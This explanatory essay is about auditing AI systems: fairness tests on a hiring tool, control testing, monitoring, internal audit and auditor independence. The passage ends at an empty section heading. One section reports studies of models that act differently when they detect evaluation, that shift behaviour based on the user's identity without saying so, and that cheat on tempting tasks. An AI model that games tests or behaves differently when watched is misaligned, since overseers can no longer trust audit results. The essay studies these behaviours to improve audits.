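The four-fifths rule in the employer's contract sets a threshold for fairness, but the auditor still has to settle which version of the tool, which jobs and what period the claim covers, and how the vendor knows each applicant's sex and race. A vendor that settles these points alone, after seeing the data, can pick whichever combination makes the tool look fairest.

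*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* describes a "criterion audit", in which an independent outsider determines whether a system meets the requirements of a law or standard. The auditor turns those requirements into conditions concrete enough to judge unambiguously from obtainable evidence, and the system must satisfy all of them. The criteria must be public, the auditors need standardized training and accreditation, and at least some of the results must be published.

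The framework's worked example has 14 criteria for hiring tools, written for New York City's bias audits. Eight concern the statistical analysis, including the dataset, the groups compared and the definition of a favorable outcome. Three require the company to make someone accountable for bias and to show that this person does the job. The last three require an assessment of how the tool could cause bias. The city's law explicitly requires only the statistics, but a company that hasn't thought about how its tool might discriminate can easily measure the wrong thing. For example, if a tool displays candidates in pages, recruiters may mostly contact those on page one. A vendor that has noticed this will compare how often men and women reach page one, while a vendor that hasn't may report only average scores.

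An auditor can run tests directly or verify tests that the auditee has run. The framework uses verification. The auditor interviews staff to learn how the system works, reviews the documents the auditee submits, checks that this evidence is genuine, publishes a report and issues a certificate. Verification costs less when the auditee already has an internal audit team. The framework also argues that auditors who do their own testing cannot judge it impartially. This concern is reasonable for test design, but verification lets the auditee decide what evidence exists, and the framework concedes that direct testing may protect better against rubber-stamping. All six authors work for BABL AI, a company that sells these audits.

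It also helps to check whether a criterion applies to the tool's results or only to the vendor's analysis of them. One of the 14 criteria requires the vendor to disclose impact ratios, which compare the groups' selection rates, but sets no minimum ratio. A vendor could meet that criterion even if its tool fell well short of the four-fifths rule.

### Documents and interviews

For the hiring tool, an auditor would request the design documents, the vendor's instructions to the model, past bias tests, the change log and complaints from applicants. These records alone may reveal a contradiction, such as a release that came before the bias test it depended on. But they can't show that staff follow a written policy, and there will be no document about a risk that nobody considered.

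Outside auditors may need interviews more than additional documents. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, says auditors need "access to people, primarily", and that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none. Interviews let the auditor ask a developer, a manager and a recruiter the same question and compare their answers.

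The assurance framework that Kim and colleagues published in January 2026 relies heavily on interviews. The auditor first identifies the people in six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end users and affected communities. A matrix shows how much responsibility each role has for each stage of the system's life, from the business case to monitoring after release, and an interview protocol supplies the questions. The auditor also collects data, code, models and documents, then grades each topic twice, once for the process and once for its outcome, on a scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading".

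The system as a whole receives one of four grades: the auditor had too little access to judge, the system falls below baseline expectations, it meets the baseline without evidence of best practice, or it meets best practice. Giving inadequate access its own grade is a good idea because readers might otherwise mistake a missing result for a pass.

Two of the researchers tried the framework on two real systems. They interviewed four employees at a large private firm about a tool for tagging business documents, which the firm had decommissioned. They also interviewed seven people at a public agency about a tool for allocating housing assistance, which was still in testing. The team also gave six experts a ten-minute presentation of the framework and asked for their views.

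The interviews uncovered problems that no software test would have found. A leader at the private firm said the tagging tool existed because the business was eager to show that it was doing something in AI, and a designer described "building something that no one was asking for". At the agency, an end user wanted to know how the model affected people but had no way to find out. Three successive teams had worked on that model, so some knowledge had already been lost. Kim and colleagues conclude that when money is short, assurance may be most valuable at the start of a project.

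Most of the experts considered the framework comprehensive and usable. However, one repeatedly called it too high-level, another thought it less applicable to general-purpose AI, and a third could not imagine any organization they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is early. The researchers tested their own design without a comparison group. They also collected no data, performance figures or documentation from either system, so they had little basis for testing the half of the framework that grades outcomes.

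### Testing controls

A control is useful only if people carry it out and it catches what it should. Auditors can inspect records to see whether people carried it out, and repeat the check themselves, which is called reperformance, to see whether it catches what it should. Suppose the vendor forbids any change to the tool's instructions without a new bias test. The auditor picks 25 changes from the software's change log and looks for a test report dated before each release. The sample should come from the change log because a change that nobody tested would not appear in the file of test reports.

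In reperformance, the auditor takes several of those reports, runs the same test on the same data and compares the results with the recorded ones. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* also allows the auditor to watch the vendor's staff repeat the calculation during an interview. Matching results confirm that the figure follows from the data and code, but the vendor supplies both.

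The vendor's internal auditors can sample changes every month, but a visiting auditor sees a few weeks and may arrive after staff have tidied the files. Neither can learn much from sampling about risks for which the vendor has no control in place.

### Testing the system

Black-box access is enough for many tests of behavior. Cen and Alur point out that an auditor can reuse a black-box test on different systems, or on the same system after retraining, and can also test situations that have not yet occurred. The hiring tool's auditor could submit applications for a job that the employer plans to advertise next year.

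Gray-box access to the vendor's logs would let the auditor check separately whether the software reads résumés correctly and whether the model scores them consistently. The standard argument for white-box access, made by Casper and colleagues in 2024, is still that it lets auditors attack a model more effectively, study its internal workings and retrain it to reveal hidden abilities. But Goyal and colleagues later found that deeper access adds little when the auditor only wants to measure a difference between groups.

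The wording of test questions can affect the results more than the choice of model. In June 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported on RealityTest, a benchmark of whether AI systems disclose that they are AI. Across 17 text models and six speech models, the phrasing of the question explained 26–37% of the variation in responses, while the choice of model explained 10–18%. An auditor who writes every question in the same style could get a misleading picture of the service. Outsiders can help because developers tend to test for the failures they already have in mind.

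### A fairness test on the hiring tool

The auditor examines the tool's recommendations for 200 men and 200 women. The tool recommended 60 of the men and 42 of the women, so the selection rates are 30% and 21%. The impact ratio is 0.21 ÷ 0.30 = 0.70, below the required 0.80. The tool would have reached exactly 0.80 if it had recommended six more women.

The tool broke the rule for these 400 people. A claim about the tool in general is less certain, because they are a sample and chance may explain part of the shortfall. If the tool's true rates were equal, the probability of a gap at least this large would be 3.9% by a standard test and 5.1% by a more cautious version of it. With the usual cutoff of 5%, the gap is statistically significant under the first test but not the second.

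But the contract requires a ratio of at least 0.80, not equal rates. If the tool's true ratio were exactly 0.80, about one in five samples of this size would still have a ratio of 0.70 or less. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.50 to 0.99, so the tool could fall well short of the requirement or comfortably meet it.

Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test and compare the starting hypothesis to a legal presumption. This sample is too weak to overturn a presumption that the tool complies, and it certainly doesn't overturn the opposite presumption. The parties should therefore agree on who bears the burden of proof before anyone sees the data. At these selection rates, the auditor would need more than 900 applicants in each group to make chance an unlikely explanation for a ratio below 0.80.

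A larger sample would still not show why the rates differ. Suppose the 400 people applied for two different jobs:

| Job | Men recommended | Women recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse supervisor | 54 of 150 (36%) | 27 of 75 (36%) |
| Accounts clerk | 6 of 50 (12%) | 15 of 125 (12%) |
| Both jobs | 60 of 200 (30%) | 42 of 200 (21%) |

For each job, the tool recommends men and women at the same rate. The overall gap arises because a larger share of the women applied for the job with the lower recommendation rate. Whether the vendor has broken its promise depends on whether the contract applies the rule to each job or to all applicants together. A tool can also pass overall but fail badly for one job.

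The ratio also depends on what counts as selection. The tool recommends people, but a recruiter chooses whom to interview, and someone else may decide whom to hire, so each stage can have a different ratio. If many applicants declined to state their sex, the applicants who stated it may not be typical. A passing ratio also doesn't show that the tool chooses well, since a tool that picked applicants at random would usually pass with a large enough sample.

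### Repeating the provider's tests and matching versions

Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors reproduce a sample of the vendor's own evaluations. Repeating all of them would be wasteful. The auditor should choose the sample from a complete list of the tests the vendor ran, including unpublished ones, because selective reporting is one of the main things this method can reveal. AI models often give different answers to the same input, so the auditor must decide beforehand how closely its results have to match the vendor's.

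Successfully reproducing a vendor's result shows that the vendor ran the test and reported it accurately, but not that the test was good, because the reproduction repeats any gaps in the test data. The auditor therefore also needs some private tests. Brundage and colleagues recommend running these in a secure environment where the vendor can't observe them, to reduce the risk that it prepares for them next time.

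The auditor must then confirm that the tested version is the one in use. Brundage and colleagues suggest developing statistical signatures of models for this purpose. In a simple form, an auditor could send the same few hundred prompts to the audited model and the product on sale, then check whether the patterns of answers match. If the auditor had the weights of both, they could compare the files directly.

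An audit of the hiring tool has to match more than the model, because the vendor controls the instructions and the employer may control the score needed for a recommendation. The vendor's auditors can check the deployment records, but they may not know that the developer has updated the model. An outside auditor should send some of the test applications through an ordinary customer's account, so that they go through the system the vendor is actually running.

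### When a correct test misleads

Brundage and colleagues describe four common ways in which auditors commit an abstraction error, judging a whole service or company by one part.

An auditor may examine the wrong version of a system. A frontier developer has many versions of its models, including previews for partners, versions tuned for particular customers, and internal tools with broader permissions than the public product. A vendor of hiring software might submit its standard tool for audit while its largest client uses a customized one. A favorable finding would be true of the standard tool but would mislead that client.

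A service's configuration can also change over time, and the same model can behave differently after someone relaxes a filter or connects a new tool. Some services send requests to different models depending on the user or the time of day, so even an accurate test may not describe how the service behaves for other users or at other times.

An AI service can be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still contribute to harm when other software splits the task into innocent-looking steps. A service can also fail a fairness test that each of its stages passes. Suppose the vendor's software first removes applicants who lack a certificate, and the model then scores those who remain. If women pass each stage at 85% of the men's rate, each stage meets the four-fifths rule. Over both stages, however, women pass at about 72% of the men's rate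 (0.85 × 0.85), so the tool as a whole fails the rule.

Fourth, a company may protect its public interface well but leave its model weights or internal systems exposed, so a thief can use the model without its public safeguards. For the vendor, the weak point might be an old employee account that still has access to the database of applications.

Brundage and colleagues conclude that auditors should treat the whole company as the main unit of analysis. This makes sense for a frontier developer, whose most dangerous systems may be ones it doesn't sell. The employer only needs evidence about each step between an application and a recommendation, and auditing the vendor's entire business to get it would probably cost more than the evidence is worth.

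### Models that respond to being tested

A model may also behave differently because of the test itself. Researchers at Anthropic explain that how much an alarming audit transcript matters depends on whether a similar situation could arise in real use and whether the model would then behave the same way. For their main case studies, they chose transcripts in which the model did not say it was being evaluated, but they acknowledge that this is far from sufficient.

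Auditors may find it increasingly hard to tell what a model has noticed. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports pre-deployment tests indicating that several properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving AI system are weakening.

Models can also change their behavior without mentioning the reason. *User awareness in frontier models*, an August 2026 study by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues for the non-profit lab Transluce, examined how models respond to the user's apparent identity. The researchers created 280 identities in four equal groups: well-known AI figures, unknown people at the same organizations, celebrities from other fields and ordinary Americans. Claude received the user's name, email address and background through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which normally supplies the account's email address.

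The tasks had nothing to do with who the user was. Claude had to predict its own behavior in ethical dilemmas, estimate its chance of solving hard problems, grade answers and respond to borderline harmful requests. With well-known AI figures, its confidence that it would act as it had said fell by an average of 1.4 percentage points, its estimated chance of solving a problem fell by 1.5 points, and its grades fell by 0.11 points out of 10. These differences are small, but they were much larger for some individuals. For Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, confidence fell by 5 points and suspicion of borderline requests fell by 7.3. For the linguist Emily Bender, suspicion rose by 14.

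Zhong and colleagues then compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from six families. Her identity lowered the stated confidence of 22 models, and the drop was significant for 16 of them. An older model, GLM-4.6, mentioned recognizing the user in 64% of its reasoning traces. The latest GPT and Claude models did so in under 3%, though their behavior still changed.

Zhong and colleagues did not test hiring, and most of the effects were small, so these findings do not show that a hiring tool would favor women when a famous auditor logs in. As a precaution that takes little extra work, auditors can still run part of each test under ordinary names and accounts and compare the results.

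*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study at OpenAI, examined how AI agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models succeeded less often in safety evaluations than in comparable situations in real use. Telling the models that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling them the correct or incorrect purpose of the evaluation changed their success rates substantially, in opposite directions. The gap between evaluations and real use was largest for models that most often stated a wrong purpose, so some apparent safety failures may come from models misunderstanding the test.

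A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) points in the opposite direction. In a task designed to tempt models to cheat, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began by stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. The two findings may not conflict, because the added line also hinted at what the test was for. Together they suggest that an auditor can't correct for test awareness by assuming that real behavior is always somewhat worse.

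One response is to examine real use. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors must find a way to sample a model's behavior when it has not detected the audit. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that random samples of real interactions do not let auditors anticipate new problems. Both points are right, which is a reason to use both kinds of evidence. Auditors can use tests to create rare and dangerous situations before they occur in real use, and logs to check whether the tests resemble ordinary use. Outsiders can make comparisons like Hsu and Arnesen's only if the provider shares its production data.

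### Monitoring after the audit

Because services change and tests may not match real use, an auditor has good reason to keep monitoring a service after the first report. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors review slow-moving matters, such as governance and safety culture, once or twice a year and again after a new release or a serious incident. Automated tools would continuously monitor settings, model behavior and patterns of use.

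They also propose "live certification", in which a certificate would state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and the auditor would flag or downgrade it after a material change. For the hiring tool, the auditor could suspend the fairness conclusion when the model is given new instructions, until someone repeats the test. This would be more useful to the employer than an annual certificate. However, customers will soon ignore the warnings if every minor update suspends the certificate, and auditors do not yet agree on how large a change must be to count as material.

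Monitoring can produce false alarms. Suppose the tool recommends men and women at the same true rate of 30%, and the employer receives 50 applications from each group every month. Chance alone would make the monthly figures violate the four-fifths rule nearly half the time. The auditor could combine several months of data, but would then take longer to notice a real problem.

Audits cost frontier developers much more. An audit with continuous access costs several million dollars a year, and the company must also build the necessary logging and protect its users' data. According to the AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), many monitoring techniques are new, and their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood. One common technique uses a second AI model to review an agent's actions and written reasoning. This review becomes less reliable if the reasoning leaves out what influenced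 the agent.

A simpler arrangement would be enough for the employer. The vendor could log every change to the tool, rerun a fixed set of test applications after each one, and report selection rates quarterly. An outside auditor could check those records once a year and submit some new applications of its own. This would catch most ordinary drift at a modest cost, although a vendor that deliberately falsified its logs could still go undetected between audits.

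## Internal audit: what a provider's own auditors can assure

An outside auditor who visits once a year can't watch the vendor's logs between visits, but the vendor's own employees can. Their checks count as an internal audit here only if they are part of the work of the company's audit function. That function evaluates risk management, controls and governance, and reports its findings directly to the board, which can overrule the managers being examined. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) notes that many people use the term more loosely, for any audit that employees carry out on their own company.

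### The three lines

The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international association, describes where internal audit fits in an organization in its Three Lines Model. In the first line, managers and staff make and sell the product and are responsible for its risks. In the second line, specialists challenge the first line's work and help it manage those risks. Internal audit is the third line and tells the board how well the other two are doing. According to the IIA's *Statements of Position*, a new version of the model replaced the earlier one on July 8, 2026. Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, reports that the core structure is unchanged.

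The earlier version does not mention AI safety teams or red teams (which attack a system to find its weaknesses), but its definitions make both fairly easy to classify.

| Team | Main task | Line | What the board still needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | Build the product and fix its faults | First | Whether they overlooked faults in their own work |
| Safety team | Trains the model to behave well and builds its filters | First, or second if it only advises and checks | Whether its safeguards work as it reports |
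| Red team | Attacks the system | Usually second | Whether it tried the right attacks, and whether anyone fixed what it found |
| Risk management | Lists risks, proposes limits and reports on both | Second | Whether its estimates are sound |
| Internal audit | Checks the work of all these teams | Third | Whether managers have influenced the auditors |

A safety team does not become an internal audit function just by reporting to the board. The IIA described second-line roles as "never fully independent from management", whatever their reporting lines, because their advice is part of how managers make decisions.

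According to Schuett, a chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit tells it how far it can trust that estimate. Suppose the vendor's red team finds 12 résumé formats that the hiring tool misreads. The chief risk officer tells the board that engineers have fixed 10 of them. An internal auditor asks who chose the formats to test, whether anyone retested the 10, and why the other two have not been fixed.

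### Independence from management

Internal auditors are paid by the company they examine, so their independence consists of protections against its managers. Under the IIA's model, the board hires and fires the head of internal audit (usually called the chief audit executive), receives their reports directly, and can meet them without management present. Wolters Kluwer (2024), summarizing the profession's standards, adds that the board approves the function's charter, audit plan and budget. Each of these powers removes a way for managers to stop an awkward inquiry. For example, if the vendor's head of product controlled the audit budget, they could keep auditors away from the hiring tool without refusing a request.

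Auditors also need to see the evidence. The IIA's *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) give them unrestricted access to the data and records their work requires, and direct them to look for proof of managers' statements.

Finally, auditors have to stay out of the work they examine. Under the IIA's model, they decline to give assurance on any activity they run or recently ran, and a qualified outsider does it instead. In practice the separation is often incomplete, and the IIA's *New research highlights increased synergy between internal audit and risk management* reports that roughly 32% of internal audit leaders have at least some second-line involvement. The 2026 model permits this with safeguards, so directors should ask their chief audit executive which activities internal audit also helps to run.

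None of these protections stops informal pressure. Schuett describes independence as a continuing challenge for every internal audit function, because senior managers often find unofficial ways to influence the function.

### The five stages of an internal AI audit

The Three Lines Model defines internal auditors' position in an organization, but not how they should audit an AI system. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart et al., 2020) sets out a procedure for this. Eight of its nine authors worked at Google. The audit takes place before launch and uses the company's own published AI principles as its criteria.

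1. **Scoping.** The auditors establish what the product is for and whom it could harm, with as little contact with the system as possible. They write an ethical review and an assessment of its social impact.
2. **Mapping.** They record who built what and interview those people. They also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a method from safety engineering that lists the ways a design could fail so that auditors know what to test first.
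3. **Artifact collection.** They use a checklist to gather the project's documents, including descriptions of the model and its training data.
4. **Testing.** They test the system, concentrating on the risks they ranked highest.
5. **Reflection.** They compare the results with the company's principles and report on them, so that the company can decide whether to fix, launch or abandon the product.

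Raji and colleagues illustrate the procedure with an invented company that wants its photo booths to take a picture when the customer smiles. Mapping shows that this seemingly low-stakes product could exclude people who express emotion differently, including some autistic people. The documents then show that about 78% of the faces in the training data belong to people aged 45 or under. Before running any tests, the auditors have two specific weaknesses to look for.

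The choice of criteria is the weakest part of the procedure. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that critics find AI principles vague. A threshold such as the four-fifths rule would serve auditors better. The procedure also lets auditors write missing documents themselves, which is practical, but under the IIA's rule they should not then give assurance on those documents.

Raji and colleagues do not require a report to the board either, so Schuett counts their work under the looser meaning of internal audit. A provider can still combine the two approaches by having a function that reports to the board carry out the five stages.

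### What to audit and how often

Schuett left open how a frontier developer should set up such a function. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) covers what to audit, how often, what information auditors need, and how to staff the team. One staffing option is to mix employees with outside specialists.

Internal auditors plan their work around risks rather than departments. They rate each risk, trace how it could lead to harm, and identify the controls meant to prevent or limit that harm. If the risk is a cyberattack carried out with the company's model, the controls include the tests that should reveal the model's ability to assist such attacks, the filter that should block its answers, the monitoring that should detect misuse, and the team that should respond. Each control is a candidate for an audit, and the board approves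 the final schedule. In an illustrative plan, the capability tests and the filter each get 100 days of audit work, and incident response gets 80.

Gomez and colleagues sort these audits into three levels. The ratings below are their judgments, not measurements.

| Level | What auditors examine | How quickly findings go out of date | Cost | Disruption to releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Capability tests, safety filters, the effects of safety training | Quickly | High | High |
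| System | Access controls, monitoring, protection of model weights, incident response | Moderately | Medium | Medium |
| Governance | Who can approve a release, and whether concerns reach the board | Slowly | Low | Low |
| All three together | How technical risks and decisions fit together | Slowly | High | Medium |

An audit at any one level leaves large gaps. A model-level audit doesn't show whether someone could steal the model's weights. A system-level audit can show that the company would notice when someone defeats its safeguards, but not how often that happens. Governance-level audits are the cheapest, but a company can pass one while its technical controls are failing. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, the credit-reporting company that suffered a major data breach in 2017. Equifax had documented its risks and incident procedures but left known vulnerabilities unpatched.

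They consider when to revise the audit plan separately from when to carry out the audits. Revising the plan takes little effort, and they consider a yearly plan with updates during the year the minimum for a frontier developer. Threats can change within months. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that people were still directing the cyberattacks that used its model. By November, it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did 80–90% of the work.

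Carrying out audits costs much more. Companies in other industries typically audit high-risk areas every year and low-risk areas every two to three years. Gomez and colleagues give a figure of about 110 days between a developer's major model releases. At that rate, a yearly audit would examine fewer than one release in three. They suggest keeping the yearly cycle for governance and stable systems, and auditing fast-changing areas more often after a serious incident or a jump in capabilities. If something unexpected happens, auditors could do a six-to-eight-week review that gives only limited assurance. Software could check some system controls continuously.

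More auditing isn't always better, because every interview and document request takes safety staff away from safety work. Automated checks reduce that burden, but someone then has to audit the software that performs them.

### What internal auditors need to see

Gomez and colleagues divide the evidence into four types. Structural information, such as organization charts and policies, shows what the company intends. Procedural information, such as system documentation and testing methods, shows whether its controls are well designed. Operational information, from interviews and incident records, shows whether people follow those controls. Technical information, such as logs, test results and model weights, shows how the automated parts behave.

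Auditors cannot give meaningful assurance about a model without technical information. Gomez and colleagues think auditors who lack this information should offer only limited assurance and explain what was missing.

As one test, Gomez and colleagues propose looking for a case in which the developer's safety framework stopped or changed a release. If there is none, the auditor has to find out whether the company never reached its own limits or ignored them.

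But each person given access to the weights adds to the risk of a leak. Gomez and colleagues suggest limiting general auditors to governance documents and ordinary business records. Technical auditors would examine the most sensitive material for a limited time, under monitoring, on isolated systems that prevent copying. These precautions are sensible, but they limit the unrestricted access that auditors are supposed to have under the profession's standards. If managers decide who sees what, they regain some of the control over the audit that reporting to the board was meant to take away. The chief audit executive should make that decision and tell the board about any refusal.

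### The case for internal audit

The argument for having internal auditors rests on four premises:

1. They can see evidence that outsiders cannot.
2. They can finish their work before release, while the company can still correct a fault without anyone being harmed.
3. They stay at the company, so they can follow changes and check that corrections last.
4. They report to a board that can make managers act.

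If these premises hold, a provider with internal auditors will correct some faults that outsiders would find late or never.

Some frontier developers now give external auditors much more access than in 2020, when Raji and colleagues could write that outsiders saw only a model's outputs. Internal auditors still have better access at most companies, including the vendor, and they can observe things that leave no record. Schuett suggests that they attend the meetings where staff interpret test results. He gives four reasons to be suspicious of those results: the developer may not test for some capabilities, laboratory results may not carry over to real use, the people who build a model often test it too, and most tests record what a model does without explaining why.

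Schuett also sees internal auditors as a contact point for whistleblowers. An engineer who fears retaliation from a manager could tell the auditors about a dangerous model without taking sensitive information outside the company. But internal auditors have access only to their own company, so the vendor's auditors cannot examine the frontier developer's model.

The benefit of correcting problems early is clearest for the hiring tool. If an auditor discovers before launch that it misreads two-column résumés, the provider can fix the problem before it affects any applicants, rather than after a year of use. Frontier models, however, can cause harm before release, because employees may misuse a new model or a thief may steal it. Gomez and colleagues note that outside assurance mostly does not cover internal use. To catch problems before they cause harm, internal auditors would have to start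 when employees first get access to the model rather than when the company prepares to launch it.

Internal auditors may also delay a model's launch. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before it released GPT-4, and Schuett thinks internal auditors could have found flaws that added weeks or months to that period. He argues that the delay would benefit society and possibly the company. Managers facing a competitor's launch may disagree, which is a good reason for the board to control the auditors' budget.

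Continuity is an advantage of internal audit that is harder to dispute. Internal auditors can check in June whether a correction made in January still works, and they know the company well enough to notice when a procedure has become a formality.

Most board directors work part-time and rely on executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. Internal auditors give them a second source of information. Schuett gives the example of OpenAI's board, which dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023. Directors reportedly felt that he had withheld information from them. Schuett doesn't claim that internal auditors would have changed the outcome. The episode also shows that better information helps only if the board has the power to act on it, since directors had to resign after protests from staff and the public.

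Schuett cites studies from other industries that associate internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention. That association may exist because well-run companies are more likely to have internal auditors, and he found no comparable research on frontier developers. He also expects a shortage of people who understand both auditing and frontier AI, and thinks the benefits depend mainly on the people a company hires.

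### Grading their own homework

Schuett himself warns that developers should not be able to "grade their own homework" and wants regulation to support internal audit. The objection is that internal auditors share the company's interests, that this biases their findings in its favor, and that the reader cannot detect or correct the bias. How much of this is true depends on who reads the findings.

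Suppose the vendor's auditors tell its board that the hiring tool fails the four-fifths rule. The auditors share the company's interests, but so does the board, and accurate reporting serves those interests here because directors who wrongly believe that the tool complies could face lawsuits and lose customers. The directors can also question the auditors in private, read the evidence, and pay an outsider to repeat the test. The objection is therefore weak when a well-protected audit function reports to the board on risks to the company.

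The objection to relying on internal audit is stronger if senior managers control the audit function, because the findings will protect them and the board may not notice. The objection also has some force when the harm falls on people outside the company who are unlikely to complain. Rejected applicants, for example, seldom learn why an AI tool scored them badly, so neither the auditors nor the directors have much commercial reason to investigate.

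An employer that reads a published version of the same audit is in a worse position because it cannot question the auditors or see their evidence, and the vendor decides what to publish. The auditors may be unable to correct a misleading summary, because the IIA's standards forbid them to disclose confidential information to unauthorized parties unless they have a legal or professional duty to disclose it. Verma and colleagues report that outsiders do not see internal audits as credible, partly because companies conduct them differently and rarely share the results. Publishing the results doesn't make the methods consistent or remove the conflict of interest.

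Biased findings can mislead employers more than selective publication does. Suppose 100 vendors each have one internal audit, and 20 of their tools break the four-fifths rule. The auditors catch 18 of these and pass every sound tool. If vendors publish only favorable results, employers see 82 reports, of which two, or about 2%, are wrong. Selective publication does little damage here because employers can treat a missing report as a warning. But if the auditors expect publication and turn half of their 18 adverse findings into passes, employers see 91 favorable reports, of which 11, or 12%, are wrong. The share would rise further if vendors could quietly repeat an audit until they got a pass.

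The employer should therefore ask for a list of all the audits the vendor planned and completed, and find out whether auditors or managers wrote the published text. Even if the answers are good, the report is still the vendor's statement about its own product. It deserves more weight than a sales brochure, and an outside auditor can use the records behind it, as Raji and colleagues intended.

### What frontier developers have built

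Schuett reviewed public information up to 2024 and found no frontier developer that appeared to have an internal audit function, a chief risk officer or a board risk committee. He cautioned that companies might have such structures under other names or not publicize them. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that assurance at these companies extended beyond model evaluations and security certificates to governance or compliance with their own safety frameworks.

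These two papers cite developers' documents that describe other bodies. OpenAI announced a Safety Advisory Group in 2023, along with a framework that lets its board overrule management on some safety decisions. Google DeepMind has a Responsibility and Safety Council that deals mostly with its AI principles. Anthropic requires board approval for changes to its scaling policy, which sets out safeguards for more capable models. It also has a team assigned to demonstrate how its alignment methods could fail. In 2025, Anthropic published its internal stress-testing team's review of a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models, alongside a review by METR, an outside evaluator.

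These look like management or second-line bodies under the IIA's definitions. The stress-testing team's work comes closest to auditing, but a published review does not show that the board appoints the team's leader or approves its budget. Google DeepMind's parent, Alphabet, is publicly listed, and Gomez and colleagues describe internal audit as standard in listed companies. But a group-wide audit function might never examine a dangerous-capability test.

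Developers now have another reason to create an internal audit function. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to make someone responsible for providing assurance about how they manage systemic risks, and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. Signatories can choose who provides that assurance. Verma and colleagues state that the EU's AI Act itself requires an internal audit, but they also call it a recommendation in the same chapter. Schuett finds no such requirement in the Act.

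Neither Schuett nor Gomez and colleagues identify a frontier developer that has published an internal audit charter, an audit plan for AI risks or the findings of such an audit. Their work does not cover 2026, so a developer may have set up an internal audit function since then. To judge whether it met the IIA's definition, outsiders would need to know who appoints its head, who approves its budget and what its auditors are allowed to see.

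## Third-party audit: independence, payment and competence

An employer that doubts a vendor's report on the vendor's hiring tool can ask for an audit by someone outside the company. The employer has more reason to trust this auditor than the vendor if the auditor has no stake in the result, has enough access and competence to judge the tool, and can report freely. But an outside auditor may meet none of these conditions. Raji and colleagues, who compared audit systems in finance, health care, environmental protection and other fields, warn that some third-party audits may be "functionally indistinguishable" from a company's audit of itself when the company picks and pays the auditor, sets the scope and access, and faces few consequences afterward.

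### Independence of mind and in appearance

The international ethics code for accountants divides independence into two parts. Auditors have independence of mind if their conclusions are free of influences that compromise professional judgment. They have independence in appearance if a reasonable outsider who knew the relevant facts would see no good reason to doubt their integrity or objectivity.

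An auditor's actual impartiality can differ from how impartial they appear. If the auditor's sister runs the vendor's sales department, the auditor may still judge the tool strictly on the evidence, but an employer relying on the audit cannot know that. Another auditor with no visible ties may be lenient with the vendor in the hope of a contract next year. Since nobody can inspect an auditor's state of mind, rules on independence mostly cover facts that outsiders can check, such as shareholdings, fees and previous jobs.

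The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, contains independence rules for evaluators who work inside frontier companies. Under these rules, the companies should not own or govern the evaluators' organizations or do other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on the findings. These are sensible minimum terms, but an evaluator on a flat fee could meet all of them and still want to please a client who decides whether to renew the contract.

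### How auditors come to depend on their clients

Much of the pressure on auditors comes from the client's freedom to choose them. Raji and colleagues cite studies of car inspections, which found that owners who could choose their inspector favored lenient ones, and that testing stations lost customers when they failed cars. Researchers have found similar patterns in credit ratings, supply-chain audits and accounting. This can happen without bribery, because strict auditors get less work.

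AI companies usually have the same freedom. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, claims about AI safety rely "entirely" on companies' own evaluations or on assessors the companies select. That is a fair description of the commercial market, but "entirely" is an overstatement because government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute also test models. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* adds that many assessors are small, which puts them at risk of depending financially on the companies they assess. Other sources of support reduce this risk. In a discussion of *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a contributor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, writes that losing its official relationships with developers would be unwelcome but would not threaten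 the group's existence.

An auditor that sells a client other services has more to lose by displeasing that client. Arthur Andersen, one of the world's largest accounting firms, sold the energy company Enron both auditing and consulting. Enron overstated its profits by $1.5 billion, and Raji and colleagues note that many people partly blame this on the fees Andersen earned from both services and its fear of losing such a lucrative client. Other evidence mostly supports this concern. Emissions-testing stations with more to sell passed more cars that should have failed, although a study of expert reports on company takeovers found no such effect on the reports' quality.

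Familiarity can also make auditors lenient. A study of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that monitors were more lenient with suppliers they had inspected before. A related problem arises when staff move between auditors and the companies they audit. An auditor who hopes to work for a frontier developer has a reason not to offend it, and one who has just left may be checking the work of friends. This is hard to avoid in AI auditing because many of the people who understand frontier models learned about them at the developers. Brundage, for example, led policy work at OpenAI before he founded AVERI. Auditors should disclose such a background, although it doesn't prove bias.

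### Access and freedom to report

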